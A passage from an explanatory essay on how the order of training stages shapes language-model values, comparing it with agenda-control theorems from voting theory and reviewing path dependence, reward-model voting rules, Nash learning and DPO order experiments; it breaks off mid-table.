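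The optimiser's memory also makes the bracket worse at predicting which order is better. Under AdamW, the bracket formula that Sweeney derived for plain gradient descent did close to chance, picking the better order 47.7% of the time after 5 steps on each dataset, 57.1% after 20 and 46.7% after 50. A version adapted to the optimiser's state reached 59.6% after 10 steps. In ordinary fine-tuning, it is therefore much harder to predict which order will do better than the high scores above suggest.

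In related work on image classifiers, *Process-Tensor Tomography of SGD* (2026) found that the optimiser's stored state amplified the influence of an earlier intervention on a later one and made their order matter. Resetting that state removed the effect. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists other places where a training run can store its history, including averages of past weights and samplers that choose new examples based on earlier losses. However, resetting the optimiser between stages would not remove every order effect, because the Lie bracket is present even when the optimiser has no memory.

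### Many solutions to the same training data

The bracket describes small differences near one point. Larger differences can arise because a neural network usually has many parameter settings that fit the training data about equally well but produce different behavior on new inputs. The path of training can determine which of these settings the network reaches.

Suppose a toy model scores each request for refusal by adding a weight *a* if the request contains a suspicious keyword and a weight *b* if it shows harmful intent. Both weights start at zero. Requests in dataset X have the keyword but no harmful intent, requests in dataset Y have both, and the target score is always 1. Training on X first raises *a* to 1. The model then already fits Y perfectly, so the gradient on Y is zero and *b* stays at 0. If Y comes first, both weights rise to 0.5, and training on X then raises *a* to 1 and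 leaves *b* at 0.5. The first model therefore scores a harmful request without the keyword at 0, while the second scores it at 0.5.

In the first order, the keyword feature made the intent feature unnecessary. Hebbar and Hubinger say that features learned early can "screen off" the need for others that would do a similar job. Training on X and Y together would remove the difference in this toy model, because only a = 1 and b = 0 fits both datasets. A large network has far more possible features, and many combinations of them may fit its data.

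*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* contrasts two extremes. With high path dependence, small changes to training can greatly alter how the final model generalises, and mechanisms that form early survive to the end. Hebbar and Hubinger suggest two possible causes besides the screening-off effect. A network may have several stable ways of representing the world, and it may have difficulty building a feature from several parts if none is useful alone. With low path dependence, similar runs end in much the same model whichever features they learn first. This could happen because better mechanisms replace early ones late in training, or because there are so many routes between solutions that the network does not get stuck.

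If path dependence is high, checking a model's values halfway through training is informative about the finished model, and the effects of an early intervention can last. But two laboratories that follow nearly the same recipe could end up with quite different models. If path dependence is low, their models should be more alike, but a late change could wipe out a property that had looked stable. Hebbar and Hubinger also describe a case with distinct, stable clusters of solutions, where an intervention either fades almost completely or permanently moves the network into another cluster. The bracket doesn't capture such thresholds, because it describes a difference that grows smoothly with step size.

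Hebbar and Hubinger remained mostly agnostic about which extreme is closer to the truth. Hubinger had set out evidence on both sides in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), a talk given shortly before the post. Hubinger's evidence for high path dependence included a case where the language model BERT was fine-tuned repeatedly on the same data, and some of the resulting models generalised very differently to other tests. Reinforcement learning runs with identical settings also often have very different outcomes, with some learning the task and others almost nothing.

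The main evidence for low path dependence was grokking, in which a network trained on arithmetic performs badly on new problems for a long time and then converges on an exact method. Hubinger also cited work which found that gradient descent reaches particular solutions about as often as random sampling restricted to solutions that fit the data, which suggests that the route matters little. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

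This evidence bears only indirectly on value trade-offs. The BERT runs differed only in random details, so they show that training can produce different networks, but not that the order of objectives determines which one results. Grokking involves a task with one exact answer, whereas no single balance between caution and helpfulness is correct in the same way. *Same features, different encodings* (2025) compares grokking with steady learning on three simple tasks, where both routes led to the same features in different encodings. Path dependence inside a network therefore need not produce an equally large difference in behaviour.

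A reader of Hebbar and Hubinger's post questioned whether all of machine learning falls near one extreme, since some training processes may be highly path-dependent and others not. The reader also noted that low path dependence is harder to establish, because two models must be equivalent on practically all inputs and one clear difference is enough to refute it.

### A model's influence on its own training data

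Another reply to the post argued that the main source of path dependence relevant to safety will be a model's influence on its own training data. In reinforcement learning, unlike in pretraining, the model writes the responses it learns from, so an early change in its behaviour alters the later data. The same can happen when a model trains on its own reasoning.

In the household-chemicals example, this loop could lock in helpfulness if the helpfulness stage came first. The resulting path dependence can be large even if the optimiser has no memory and each stage runs for a long time. But the reply does not show that the loop outweighs the other causes, and the bracket and the screening-off effect also operate on fixed data.

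Recent experiments show that the result of such a stage can depend strongly on the model it starts from. In *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes responses and a larger teacher model gives feedback on every token. They prepared copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen student in different ways, then trained them with the same teacher. A copy that had first received brief SFT reached 35.4% accuracy on mathematics and science tests. A copy that had first received reinforcement learning began distillation with higher accuracy than the SFT copy, at 38.5%, but fell to 28.4%, even as its output probabilities moved closer to those of the teacher, which scored about 42%.

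This result fits the reply, but it concerns accuracy. The preparatory stages also differed in kind, not only in their effect on the student's writing. In addition, the two students had different parameters, so they would respond differently even to identical data. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by training each student on responses the other had written.

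## What do theorems on agenda control prove?

Voting theorists also study order effects. In their models, an agenda setter decides which options a group votes on and in what order, while the voters and their preferences stay the same. How much the setter can change the result depends heavily on whether the voters look ahead to later votes.

### A cycle of three options

Suppose three voters rank three options as follows.

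| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | A |
| Voter 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle.

If the group votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, there are three possible agendas.

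| First vote | Introduced last | Outcome if votes are sincere | Outcome if voters look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | C | C | B |
| B against C | A | A | C |
| A against C | B | B | A |

A sincere voter picks whichever of the two options on offer they prefer. If everyone votes sincerely, the option introduced last always wins, because the only option that could beat it has already lost. For example, B would beat C, but A eliminates B before C is introduced. A setter who wants C to win therefore only has to introduce it last.

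Voters who look ahead reverse this result, so the option introduced last never wins. On the first agenda, they can see that A would lose to C in the second vote and that B would beat C, so the first vote is in effect a choice between C and B. Voter 1 likes A best and C least, so they vote for B, which goes on to win. The setter can still make any of the three options win, but needs a different agenda.

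The setter loses this power if one option beats every other in a head-to-head vote. Such an option, called a Condorcet winner, wins on all three agendas whether or not the voters look ahead.

### From any policy to any other

Many policies have several dimensions, such as the level of taxation and the share of spending that goes to defence. We can treat each policy as a point in space and assume that each voter has an ideal point and prefers whichever policy is closer to it. With two or more dimensions, there is almost never a policy that beats or ties every other in a majority vote. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that without such a policy, a chain of majority votes leads from any policy to any other. An agenda setter can therefore bring about their own ideal, however extreme, if they know everyone's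 preferences, can hold as many votes as they need, and all voters choose the option they prefer in each vote.

Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) explain the geometry using median lines in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*. A median line has no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side. If the setter moves the policy straight across a median line, to just short of the old policy's mirror image, the new policy is closer to every voter whose ideal point is on the line or beyond it. With an odd number of voters, those voters are a majority.

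In one example, three voters are at the corners of an equilateral triangle, at (0, 2), (−1.73, −1) and (1.73, −1), and the policy starts at the centre. Each side of the triangle is a median line, and the agenda setter crosses a different one at each vote.

| | Policy | In favour | Distance from voter 1 | From voter 2 | From voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | – | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
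| Vote 1 | (0, −1.9) | 2 and 3 | 3.90 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Vote 2 | (3.29, 0) | 1 and 3 | 3.85 | 5.12 | 1.85 |
| Vote 3 | (−3.29, 3.8) | 1 and 2 | 3.75 | 5.05 | 6.95 |

Every proposal passes by two votes to one, yet after three votes the policy is much further from what each voter wants than it was at the start. Each voter gained slightly from two of the votes and lost heavily from the other.

The setter can repeat this move to take the policy as far out as they like. They then propose the point they want, which wins because a majority is closer to it than to the distant policy. In this triangle, a point beats any policy more than 2 units further from the centre than it is. The policy is 5.03 units out after the third vote, so the setter could win a fourth vote with any point up to 3 units from the centre.

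The method fails if all the median lines pass through a single point, which is then a Condorcet winner. Reflecting a policy across any of these lines leaves it at the same distance from that point, so no majority will vote to move it further away.

### The pull towards the centre

McKelvey's theorem places no limit on the number of votes needed, and Feld and colleagues show that the number can be impractically large. They use the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line. In the triangle, the yolk is the inscribed circle, and its radius r is 1. When r is zero, all the median lines meet at one point and there is a Condorcet winner, so r measures how far the voters are from having one.

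One vote can move the policy at most 2r further from the centre of the yolk. After k votes, a policy that started at distance d is therefore at most d + 2kr from the centre. If r is 0.1, a setter who starts at the centre and wants a policy 10 units away needs at least 50 votes. But the setter can reach any point closer to the centre than the current policy in at most two votes, whatever the size of the yolk.

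To get near the outward limit, the setter must also make proposals that swing from one side of the space to the other, as in the table. A rule or custom against large changes makes this much harder. Feld and colleagues calculate the effect for a yolk of radius 1 when no proposal can differ from the current policy by more than 6 units. From 2 units out, the setter can still gain the full 2 units in one vote. From 10 units out, they can gain at most 0.58, and from 30 units out, at most 0.20.

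Procedure can also restrict the agenda setter. Anglo-American parliamentary practice normally puts the status quo to the vote last, so the final policy has to beat it directly. However many votes come before, that policy can be at most 2r further from the centre of the yolk than the status quo is. Adding voters probably shrinks the yolk, so Feld and colleagues expect it to be small in most large groups, though they do not prove this. If they are right, these limits are usually severe.

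### A setter who adapts to each vote

Sincere voting is a strong assumption when a group knows the agenda in advance. Shepsle and Weingast showed in 1984 that a setter who must fix the whole agenda beforehand, facing voters who look ahead, can only obtain policies that the status quo does not "cover". Policy A covers policy B if a majority prefers A to B and every policy that beats A also beats B. In spatial voting, this means the outcome can be at most 4r farther from the centre than the status quo is. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987) argued that this result understates the setter's influence, because real legislatures also use types of agenda that the earlier work left out.

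*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) instead drops the fixed agenda. In each round of the model, the setter makes a proposal and the group votes between it and the current default. The winner becomes the new default, and the setter chooses the next proposal in response. The winner of the last round takes effect. Everyone anticipates how later rounds will go, and the setter cannot commit to later proposals in advance.

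Their example has four policies and starts with z as the default.

| | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Setter | w, x, y, z |
| Voter 1 | z, w, x, y |
| Voter 2 | x, y, z, w |
| Voter 3 | y, z, w, x |

We can solve a three-round game by working backwards. In the last round, the setter proposes their favourite among the policies that a majority prefers to the default. This turns z into y, y into x, and x into w, and leaves w unchanged. With two rounds left, the default moves two steps along this chain, so z ends as x and y ends as w.

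In the first round, the setter proposes y. Voters know that if y passes, the final policy will be w, and that if y fails, it will be x. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so they vote for y, even though voter 1 thinks y is the worst of the four policies. The setter then proposes x and finally w, and both pass with the same two votes. The group ends up with w, although all three voters prefer z, the policy it started with. They cannot keep z, because a majority would replace it with y in a final vote. With a fixed agenda, the setter could have done no better than x.

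Ali and colleagues call preferences "manipulable" if, for every policy except the setter's favourite, there is another policy that the setter and a majority both strictly prefer. They assume a finite list of policies and no ties in anyone's ranking, and prove that, with enough rounds, the setter gets their favourite in every equilibrium and from every default if and only if preferences are manipulable. In an equilibrium, nobody would gain at any stage by changing their own strategy. One round fewer than the number of policies is always enough. If a majority in the example preferred x to w, the chain would stop at x, and extra rounds would not help a setter who started from z.

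The condition is easier to meet with more dimensions. With one dimension, no change to a policy between the setter's ideal and the median voter's can benefit both the setter and a majority. With two, the condition fails whenever the setter's ideal lies outside the region spanned by the voters' ideals. With three or more, it almost always holds. The setter is close to indifferent about small moves at right angles to the direction of their ideal, and in three dimensions there are enough such moves that a majority will almost always favour one of them. The setter can then tilt that move slightly towards their ideal without losing the majority.

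A setter facing a vote on one or two issues can therefore gain by adding another issue, even one already settled as the setter wishes. Adding money transfers also makes any policy problem manipulable, and three rounds are enough to manipulate it under majority rule.

The setter's power in this model depends on a deadline. Ali and colleagues cite work on negotiations with no final round, in which the chance of endless reconsideration severely constrains the setter. The size of the yolk also still limits how quickly policy can move. A majority must prefer each policy in the chain to the one before, so each step can move outwards by at most 2r. The setter in the earlier example would still need at least 50 rounds to move policy 10 units.

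### The last proposer

Controlling only the final proposal can be enough to decide the outcome. Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo (2006), in *The Power of the Last Word in Legislative Policy Making*, studied legislatures where members take turns making proposals and each successful proposal becomes the new default. But if there is a Condorcet winner, it becomes the final policy as long as a majority of members get to propose or one proposer likes it best.

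The result is very different for "pork-barrel" policies, which are bundles of projects that each benefit one member at a cost to all. Under fairly mild conditions on the costs and benefits, the outcome is only the last proposer's own project. This requires either that the last proposer also has an earlier turn, or that more than a bare majority of members make proposals.

In an example that ignores ties, five legislators each have a project that is worth 4 to its sponsor and costs every legislator 1. If nothing has passed by the final round, the last proposer has to include two colleagues' projects to win their votes. Those three each gain 1, and the other two each lose 3. The two anticipate this, so in an earlier round they join the last proposer in passing only the last proposer's project. The last proposer then gains 3 instead of 1, and the two lose 1 each instead of 3. The last proposer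 leaves that project in place, so four of the five end up worse off than if the legislature had done nothing.

Allowing more proposers therefore concentrates power in this case, but it protects the majority's choice when there is a Condorcet winner. The basic theorem assumes that everyone knows the order of proposers and the number of rounds, but Bernheim and colleagues show that in a large group the last proposer almost certainly prevails even if members know relatively little about either.

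### Agendas in real committees

Whether committee members vote sincerely or look ahead is an empirical question. Charles Plott and Michael Levine studied it in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), after facing it in their own flying club. The club had to choose a fleet of aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting. Members had strong and conflicting opinions about the few hundred fleets that were still possible. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda.

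In experiments where committees eliminated options one step at a time, the agenda had a major effect on the final choice. The researchers concluded that, within a range of circumstances, it appears possible to control a group's decision through the agenda alone. They did not know how wide that range was, or exactly which principles the influence rested on. The committee members also had little opportunity to talk to one another, and there are theoretical reasons to expect the agenda to matter less when members can.

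### Earlier decisions that bind later ones

So far, each vote could overturn the result of the previous one. Courts and governments, however, often treat their earlier decisions as fixed. List (2004) models this process in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*. An agent, either a person or a group, considers logically connected propositions one at a time. If earlier decisions imply an answer, the agent must accept it. Otherwise, the agent follows its initial disposition, the view it would take of the proposition considered in isolation.

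Imagine a town council that has to decide on three propositions:

- p: the factory's emissions are above the safe limit.
- If p then q: if they are above the limit, the factory should close.
- q: the factory should close.

| | p | If p then q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Councillor 2 | yes | no | no |
| Councillor 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each councillor's views are consistent, but the majority's are not. If the council takes the propositions from left to right, it accepts p and "if p then q", so it must accept q against the wishes of two councillors, and the factory closes. If it starts with q, it rejects q and accepts p, so it must reject "if p then q", and the factory stays open. In both orders, the council overrides the majority on the last proposition, whereas in the Condorcet cycle with sincere votes the last option won.

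List first proves that two orders can lead to contradictory decisions if and only if the agent's initial dispositions are inconsistent. In a weaker form of path dependence, one order settles a question that another leaves open. For example, someone might accept p and "if p then q" but have no view on q. They have to accept q if it comes last, but not if it comes first. This happens when an agent's dispositions are consistent but leave out something they imply.

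An individual can avoid both problems by being consistent and accepting everything that follows from their views. A group can still face them even if all its members are perfectly rational. List's second result concerns voting rules that decide the group's disposition on each proposition from the members' views on that proposition alone. No such rule can guarantee path independence if it gives every member equal weight, allows any consistent combination of individual views, and always reaches a decision on every proposition.

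The third result concerns manipulation. An agenda setter can get the factory closed by putting q last, or keep it open by putting q first. Councillors can also manipulate the outcome by misstating their views. If q comes last, councillor 2 can keep the factory open by voting against p, despite believing it. The council then rejects p, accepts "if p then q", and is free to reject q. List proves that, under majority voting and similar rules, no individual has an incentive to misstate their views when the outcome doesn't depend on the order. When it does depend on the order, someone may have that incentive even if the group never changes its agenda.

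List also gives the example of a government in which majorities want to spend more on education, on health and on defence, but everyone opposes higher taxes. All its members agree that it can afford only two of the increases without raising taxes. If the government considers taxes first and defence last, it drops the increase in defence spending. If it considers taxes last, it has to raise them despite everyone's opposition.

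A group can escape the second result by giving up one of its conditions. It can require unanimity, which removes path dependence but leaves every disputed question undecided. It can require a large enough supermajority, which rules out contradictory outcomes but not the weaker kind of path dependence. For three propositions, the supermajority must be more than two-thirds. Fewer than a third of the members then reject each accepted proposition, so at least one member accepts them all, and they must be consistent. The council's two-to-one majorities are exactly two-thirds, so it would decide nothing under this rule. A group can also let one member dictate every answer.

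The remaining route depends on how the members disagree. If we can line them up from left to right so that the supporters of each proposition are all on one side of its opponents, the majority view matches that of the member in the middle, so it is consistent and the order in which the propositions are decided makes no difference. We can't line up the three councillors in this way, because each of them is alone on one proposition and so all three would have to stand at one of the two ends.

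*The Condorcet set* (Nehring, Pivato and Puppe, 2014) provides a way to measure how much the setter can still decide when none of these routes is available. A consistent set of answers belongs to the Condorcet set if no other consistent set agrees with the majority on all the same propositions and at least one more. The paper proves that these are exactly the outcomes a group can reach by voting on the propositions in some order, with earlier decisions binding later ones. The council's Condorcet set has three members, and each overrides the majority on one proposition. Every proposition is accepted in one member and rejected in another, so the setter can get either answer to any single question, though not any combination of answers.

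On some questions the set always has just one member. In an example from Nehring and colleagues, 20% of people want no inheritance tax, 35% want a rate of 10% and 45% want a rate of 50%. A majority of 80% wants a rate of at least 10%, and a majority of 55% wants less than 50%. These answers are consistent, so the result is 10% whatever the order of the votes.

In other settings, a slight inconsistency in the majority view is enough to let the setter control the outcome on every proposition, as in McKelvey's theorem. Nehring and colleagues show that this can happen when a group ranks alternatives or sorts items into classes. Majorities can also be inconsistent when a group chooses a committee or divides a budget, and with some combinations of views the order of decisions can matter a great deal. But in these two settings, a slight inconsistency is not enough to let the setter control the outcome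 on every proposition.

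## Do the agenda theorems apply to training a model?

The agenda theorems are about people voting on policies, and no published theorem appears to extend them to training a model in stages. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) covers many links between voting theory and preference training, but not this one. The comparison below is therefore an original argument by analogy. The analogy mostly fails for standard preference training, but works better when developers compare whole models, such as when deciding whether to release a new version.

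### Matching the parts

| Voting | Training | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Checkpoints, or single responses | Nobody can list every possible model |
| Voters | Annotators, or objectives | The developer chooses them |
| Status quo | The current model | A stage can replace it without a vote |
| Agenda | The order of the stages | Later stages can undo earlier ones |
| Agenda setter | The developer | The developer also controls the data |

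The current model corresponds well to the status quo, because each stage starts from it. In their sequential runs, Tamine and colleagues chose which checkpoint to carry forward using only validation examples from the dataset they had just trained on, so examples from earlier datasets did not count toward the choice.

The options are harder to match. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) considers three possibilities: the responses to a prompt, the probability distributions over those responses, and all possible parameter settings of the network. It calls the last conceptually intractable. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) adds that an election usually has a short, fixed list of candidates, whereas annotators see only samples from an infinite set of responses. The reward model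 then has to score responses that no annotator has seen, a step with no counterpart in the agenda theorems.

If the objectives are the voters, there must be at least three, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, to produce a Condorcet cycle. In such a cycle, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Helpfulness and harmlessness alone can't produce one, because a majority of two voters means both of them.

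### Preference training as a Borda count

A standard reward model gives each response a single score. If A scores higher than B, and B higher than C, then A scores higher than C, so the scores can't form a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that some reward model can reproduce the majority's preferences if and only if those preferences contain no Condorcet cycle. When there is a cycle, fitting the reward model removes it, so an agenda setter can no longer exploit it.

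The fitted scores follow a different voting rule. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with five people choosing a favourite colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue is the Condorcet winner, since three of the five prefer it to each of the other colours.

The Borda count gives a colour one point each time a person ranks it above another colour. Red gets two points from each of the first two people and one from each of the other three, for a total of 7. Blue gets 6 and green gets 2, so red wins. Halpern and colleagues explain that the best-fitting reward model also ranks responses by their Borda scores, if data is unlimited and each response can have its own score. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 2,048 artificial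 comparisons with these preferences, it chose red almost every time.

The Borda count adds up all the comparisons, so the order in which annotators made them doesn't affect the best-fitting scores. The choice of options does affect them. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues left out green, which nobody ranks first, the model switched from red to blue.

How often each option appears in comparisons also matters. Suppose the developer draws pairs of responses at random, and green makes up a share g of the draws. Red always beats green, while blue beats green 60% of the time, so red's win rate against green is 0.4 higher than blue's. Against a red or blue opponent, blue's win rate is 0.1 higher than red's, counting a comparison of a colour with itself as half a win. Red therefore scores higher than blue if 0.4g is greater than 0.1(1 − g), or when g is more than one fifth.

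The order of training can therefore affect the outcome after all. If the current model writes the responses that annotators compare, an earlier stage that cut green from a third of responses to a tenth would change the winner of the next stage from red to blue. More data would not prevent this, because no single set of scores fits these preferences exactly, and the best-fitting scores depend on which comparisons are common.

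The result also depends on how developers prepare the data. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers replace the individual judgements on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. The scores then rank responses by how many head-to-head contests they win (the Copeland rule), and blue comes first.

### Training stages are not votes

McKelvey's agenda setter has to find a committee majority for each move. A developer has more power in this respect, because a gradient step needs no approval. A stage that trains only on harmlessness moves the model towards harmlessness even if this makes it worse on every other value.

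Sincere voting on a Condorcet cycle favours the last option, and training often favours the last objective, but the causes differ. The last option wins because the option that would beat it has already been eliminated, while the last objective benefits because the final stage of training optimises only for it.

List's model of binding decisions fits even less well, because a later training stage need not preserve the effects of an earlier one. In the four settings Bhandari and colleagues studied, later training sometimes weakened an earlier preference, sometimes left it stable and sometimes strengthened it.

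Developers can keep earlier objectives in force by continuing to train on them. *STAGE* (2026) does this with an inventory of 15 preference dimensions. It first tests each objective briefly to decide the order, then adds objectives in stages while keeping the earlier ones active. Each new stage begins when the rewards look stable enough or enough time has passed. In voting terms, this is like adding voters without removing any. If the final stage, with every objective active, reached a single joint optimum, the order in which objectives were added would not affect the result.

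The largest difference is that a developer chooses the voters, while agenda setters in the theorems must take the voters' preferences as given. A developer who wants a more cautious model can collect more harmlessness data, recruit different annotators or rewrite their instructions. Dai and Fleisig note that the prompts often come from a hand-picked set, with no guarantee about which annotators judge which responses. Clever ordering would therefore matter most to a developer who could not easily change the data.

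### How common are cycles?

Agenda control by majority vote requires that no option beats all the others. Liu and colleagues argue that this is usually the case when there are many possible responses. They assume that each annotator ranks the responses partly at random, with better responses more likely to rank highly. With three annotators and n responses, the probability that one response beats all the others falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 much faster as n grows.

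These results depend on the rankings being random and on the limit on how much better one response can be than another. Real annotators may agree almost completely that a clear answer is better than gibberish. A cycle among poor responses would also matter little in practice.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) provides some evidence from 15,001 real votes between pairs of 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds of winning could not be explained by giving each model a single score, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise (p = 0.008). The excess is small, and combining votes from different people and prompts could have caused it. It also doesn't establish that any Condorcet cycles exist, since the five people choosing colours show the same kind of misfit even though blue beats both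 alternatives.

Cycles are easier to find when the criterion changes between comparisons. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes artificial datasets built from ratings of the same responses for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. One response might beat a second on honesty, the second might beat a third on helpfulness, and the third might beat the first on another criterion. This resembles staged training more closely than a majority vote does, because each step depends on one objective. But the researchers selected these cases because they formed cycles, so the datasets can't be used to estimate how common such cycles are.

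### Comparing each model with the last

The analogy is closer when annotators compare responses from the current model and the developer repeatedly trains on the results. *COMAL* (2024) tests this on three responses, where c beats b, b beats a, and a beats c. Repeated rounds of DPO never converge. Each round leaves the model giving one response almost every time. The new comparisons then favour the response that beats it, so the next round switches the model to that one. A model that starts at a would go to b, then c, then back to a. A developer could get any of the three by choosing when to stop.

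This doesn't happen under all settings. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) finds that training which always stays close to the deployed model generally keeps cycling when preferences are cyclic. But it proves that under some settings, training converges to the same mixture of responses from any starting point, whatever the preferences. The stopping time then matters less the longer training continues.

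A release decision can also be a vote between a candidate and the status quo. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's social chat characters. Before the public launch, annotators compared new versions with the previous one and preferred the new one between 50.2% and 52.5% of the time. These narrow wins alone would not rule out a cycle, but the win rate against a fixed competitor, GPT-4o, also rose from 37.4% for version 3 to 46.2% for version 7, which suggests real progress by the annotators' standards.

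After launch, Meta compared versions by giving them to random groups of users for a week and measuring engagement. A single measure makes cycles unlikely, because it gives each version a number that can be ranked. The result of a comparison still depended on which conversations served as the voters. Before version 12's test, Meta's reward models gave it a 70.7% win rate over its predecessor on user conversations but only 43.7% on internal ones. In the test, its depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had overfitted the reward model.

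Two safeguards would limit a developer's ability to lead a model far from its starting point through a series of small wins. The first is to compare each candidate with several earlier versions as well as the latest, which would expose a cycle. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) recommends tournaments for a similar reason, since a single baseline can give unstable rankings when an AI judge's preferences are cyclic. The second is to set a fixed minimum standard, because no sequence of comparisons could then take a model below it. Meta released only models that passed automated safety checks and testing by people trying to provoke bad behaviour.

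### Stages that protect earlier objectives

Some training methods try to prevent later stages from damaging earlier objectives. In voting terms, this gives each objective a veto. Vetoes rule out the long sequences of votes in McKelvey's theorem that leave every voter worse off, but they can make the outcome depend more on the order of the training stages.

Suppose a model scores 5 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and the squares of the two scores can't add up to more than 100. If the first stage raises helpfulness as far as possible without lowering harmlessness, the model ends that stage at about 8.7 for helpfulness and 5 for harmlessness. It is now on the Pareto frontier, so the second stage can't raise harmlessness without lowering helpfulness. If harmlessness is trained first, the two scores are reversed. All the available gains go to whichever objective is trained first, much as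 early decisions constrain later ones in List's model.

Real methods may not protect earlier objectives this strictly. *OrthAlign* (2025) restricts later updates to directions meant not to interfere with earlier training. When harmlessness was trained first, the model was harmless 88.1% of the time and won 71.1% of helpfulness comparisons. When helpfulness was trained first, it was harmless 92.7% of the time and won 61.9%. Each value did better when it was trained last, the opposite of what a strict veto would produce. The paper describes the method as robust to order because the averages of the two scores were close, at 79.6 and 77.3, but the balance between the two values shifted considerably.

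### A developer who inspects each checkpoint

Developers can also change their plans during training. *LLMZero* (2026) uses AI agents to choose the next training settings after seeing the results of earlier phases, and to decide which checkpoint to resume from. The aim is a better validation score, but the procedure resembles the way Ali and colleagues' agenda setter adapts each proposal to the current default. The developer can also return to an earlier checkpoint without a vote, which the agenda setter cannot do.

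Their theorem applies only if somebody has to approve each change. A developer who needed approval from annotators or a review board could use the same strategy if, for every model except the developer's favourite, there were another that both the developer and the approvers preferred to it. A developer who doesn't need approval needs only the data and computing power to make the change.

*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of their paper, also considers a setter who can commit to a strategy in advance. This setter gets their favourite among all the policies that a chain of majority votes can reach. A developer would have the same reach without commitment if annotators judged only the two models in front of them, because they wouldn't anticipate later comparisons. The deadline, which matters so much with far-sighted voters,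 would then matter only because it limits the number of steps.

### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

One way to remove the agenda is to use a maximal lottery, which considers all the pairwise preferences together without reducing them to scores. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average. If one response beats every other, the lottery always selects it, so the five people get blue. In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. If all three margins are equal, each response has a probability of one third.

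Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards this target. It sets up a game between two models in which each is rewarded when people prefer its response. At the Nash equilibrium, neither model can do better by changing its own strategy, and *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) notes that the resulting model wins at least 50% of comparisons against any other. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this equilibrium is a maximal lottery if people who are indifferent choose at random. In their experiment with cyclic preferences, a method of this type gave each colour about a third of the time, while standard training settled arbitrarily on green.

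The equilibrium depends on the whole table of preferences, so an agenda setter has no first or last comparison to choose. The drawback is that the model answers at random when preferences form a cycle. A user who asks the question about household chemicals might be refused at first but could keep asking until the model gave the blunt answer.

Training also has to reach the equilibrium. Some methods guarantee only that the average of all the models produced during training approaches it, and running all those models together is impractical. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) and *COMAL* guarantee that the final model converges, and *COMAL* converged in the three-response example where repeated DPO cycled.

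Even then, the order of stages can matter. In practice, Nash learning includes a KL penalty, and Halpern and colleagues note that this ties the equilibrium to the reference policy. With ordinary rewards, two ideal stages give the same model in either order because the rewards add up. This isn't true in general for Nash stages, because the value of a response depends on the opposing model's responses, which change from one stage to the next.

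Suppose Nash learning is run in two stages on three responses that start out equally likely, with a penalty strength of 0.5. In the cyclic stage, everyone prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. In the other stage, everyone prefers a to both b and c, and is indifferent between b and c. If the cyclic stage comes first, it changes nothing, and the second stage leaves c with a probability of 21%. If the cyclic stage comes second, c ends at 31%, because a is already common and c gains more from beating it. With Nash learning, the order of comparisons within a stage doesn't matter, but a developer who runs several stages still sets an agenda by choosing their order.

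## What happens when the same objectives are trained in opposite orders?

Bhandari and colleagues ran their two rounds of DPO in both orders for four pairs of objectives. Every run started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained as an assistant. They used LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The added matrices had about 1% as many parameters as the full model.

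The pairs of objectives came from four public datasets. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's collection of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences. PKU-SafeRLHF covers the same two objectives, but many of its harmlessness response pairs compare a refusal with a clearly unsafe answer, which gives a much stronger training signal. Bhandari and colleagues took verbosity (the amount of detail) and coherence from HelpSteer2. They took instruction following and honesty, which tend to reward the same responses, from UltraFeedback.

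The table gives preference accuracy, on which the original model scores 50%. The "Alone" column gives accuracy after one round of training on that value, and the other two columns are for models trained on both values.

| Dataset | Value | Alone | Both, this value first | Both, this value last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | 67.0% | 61.4% | 59.7% |
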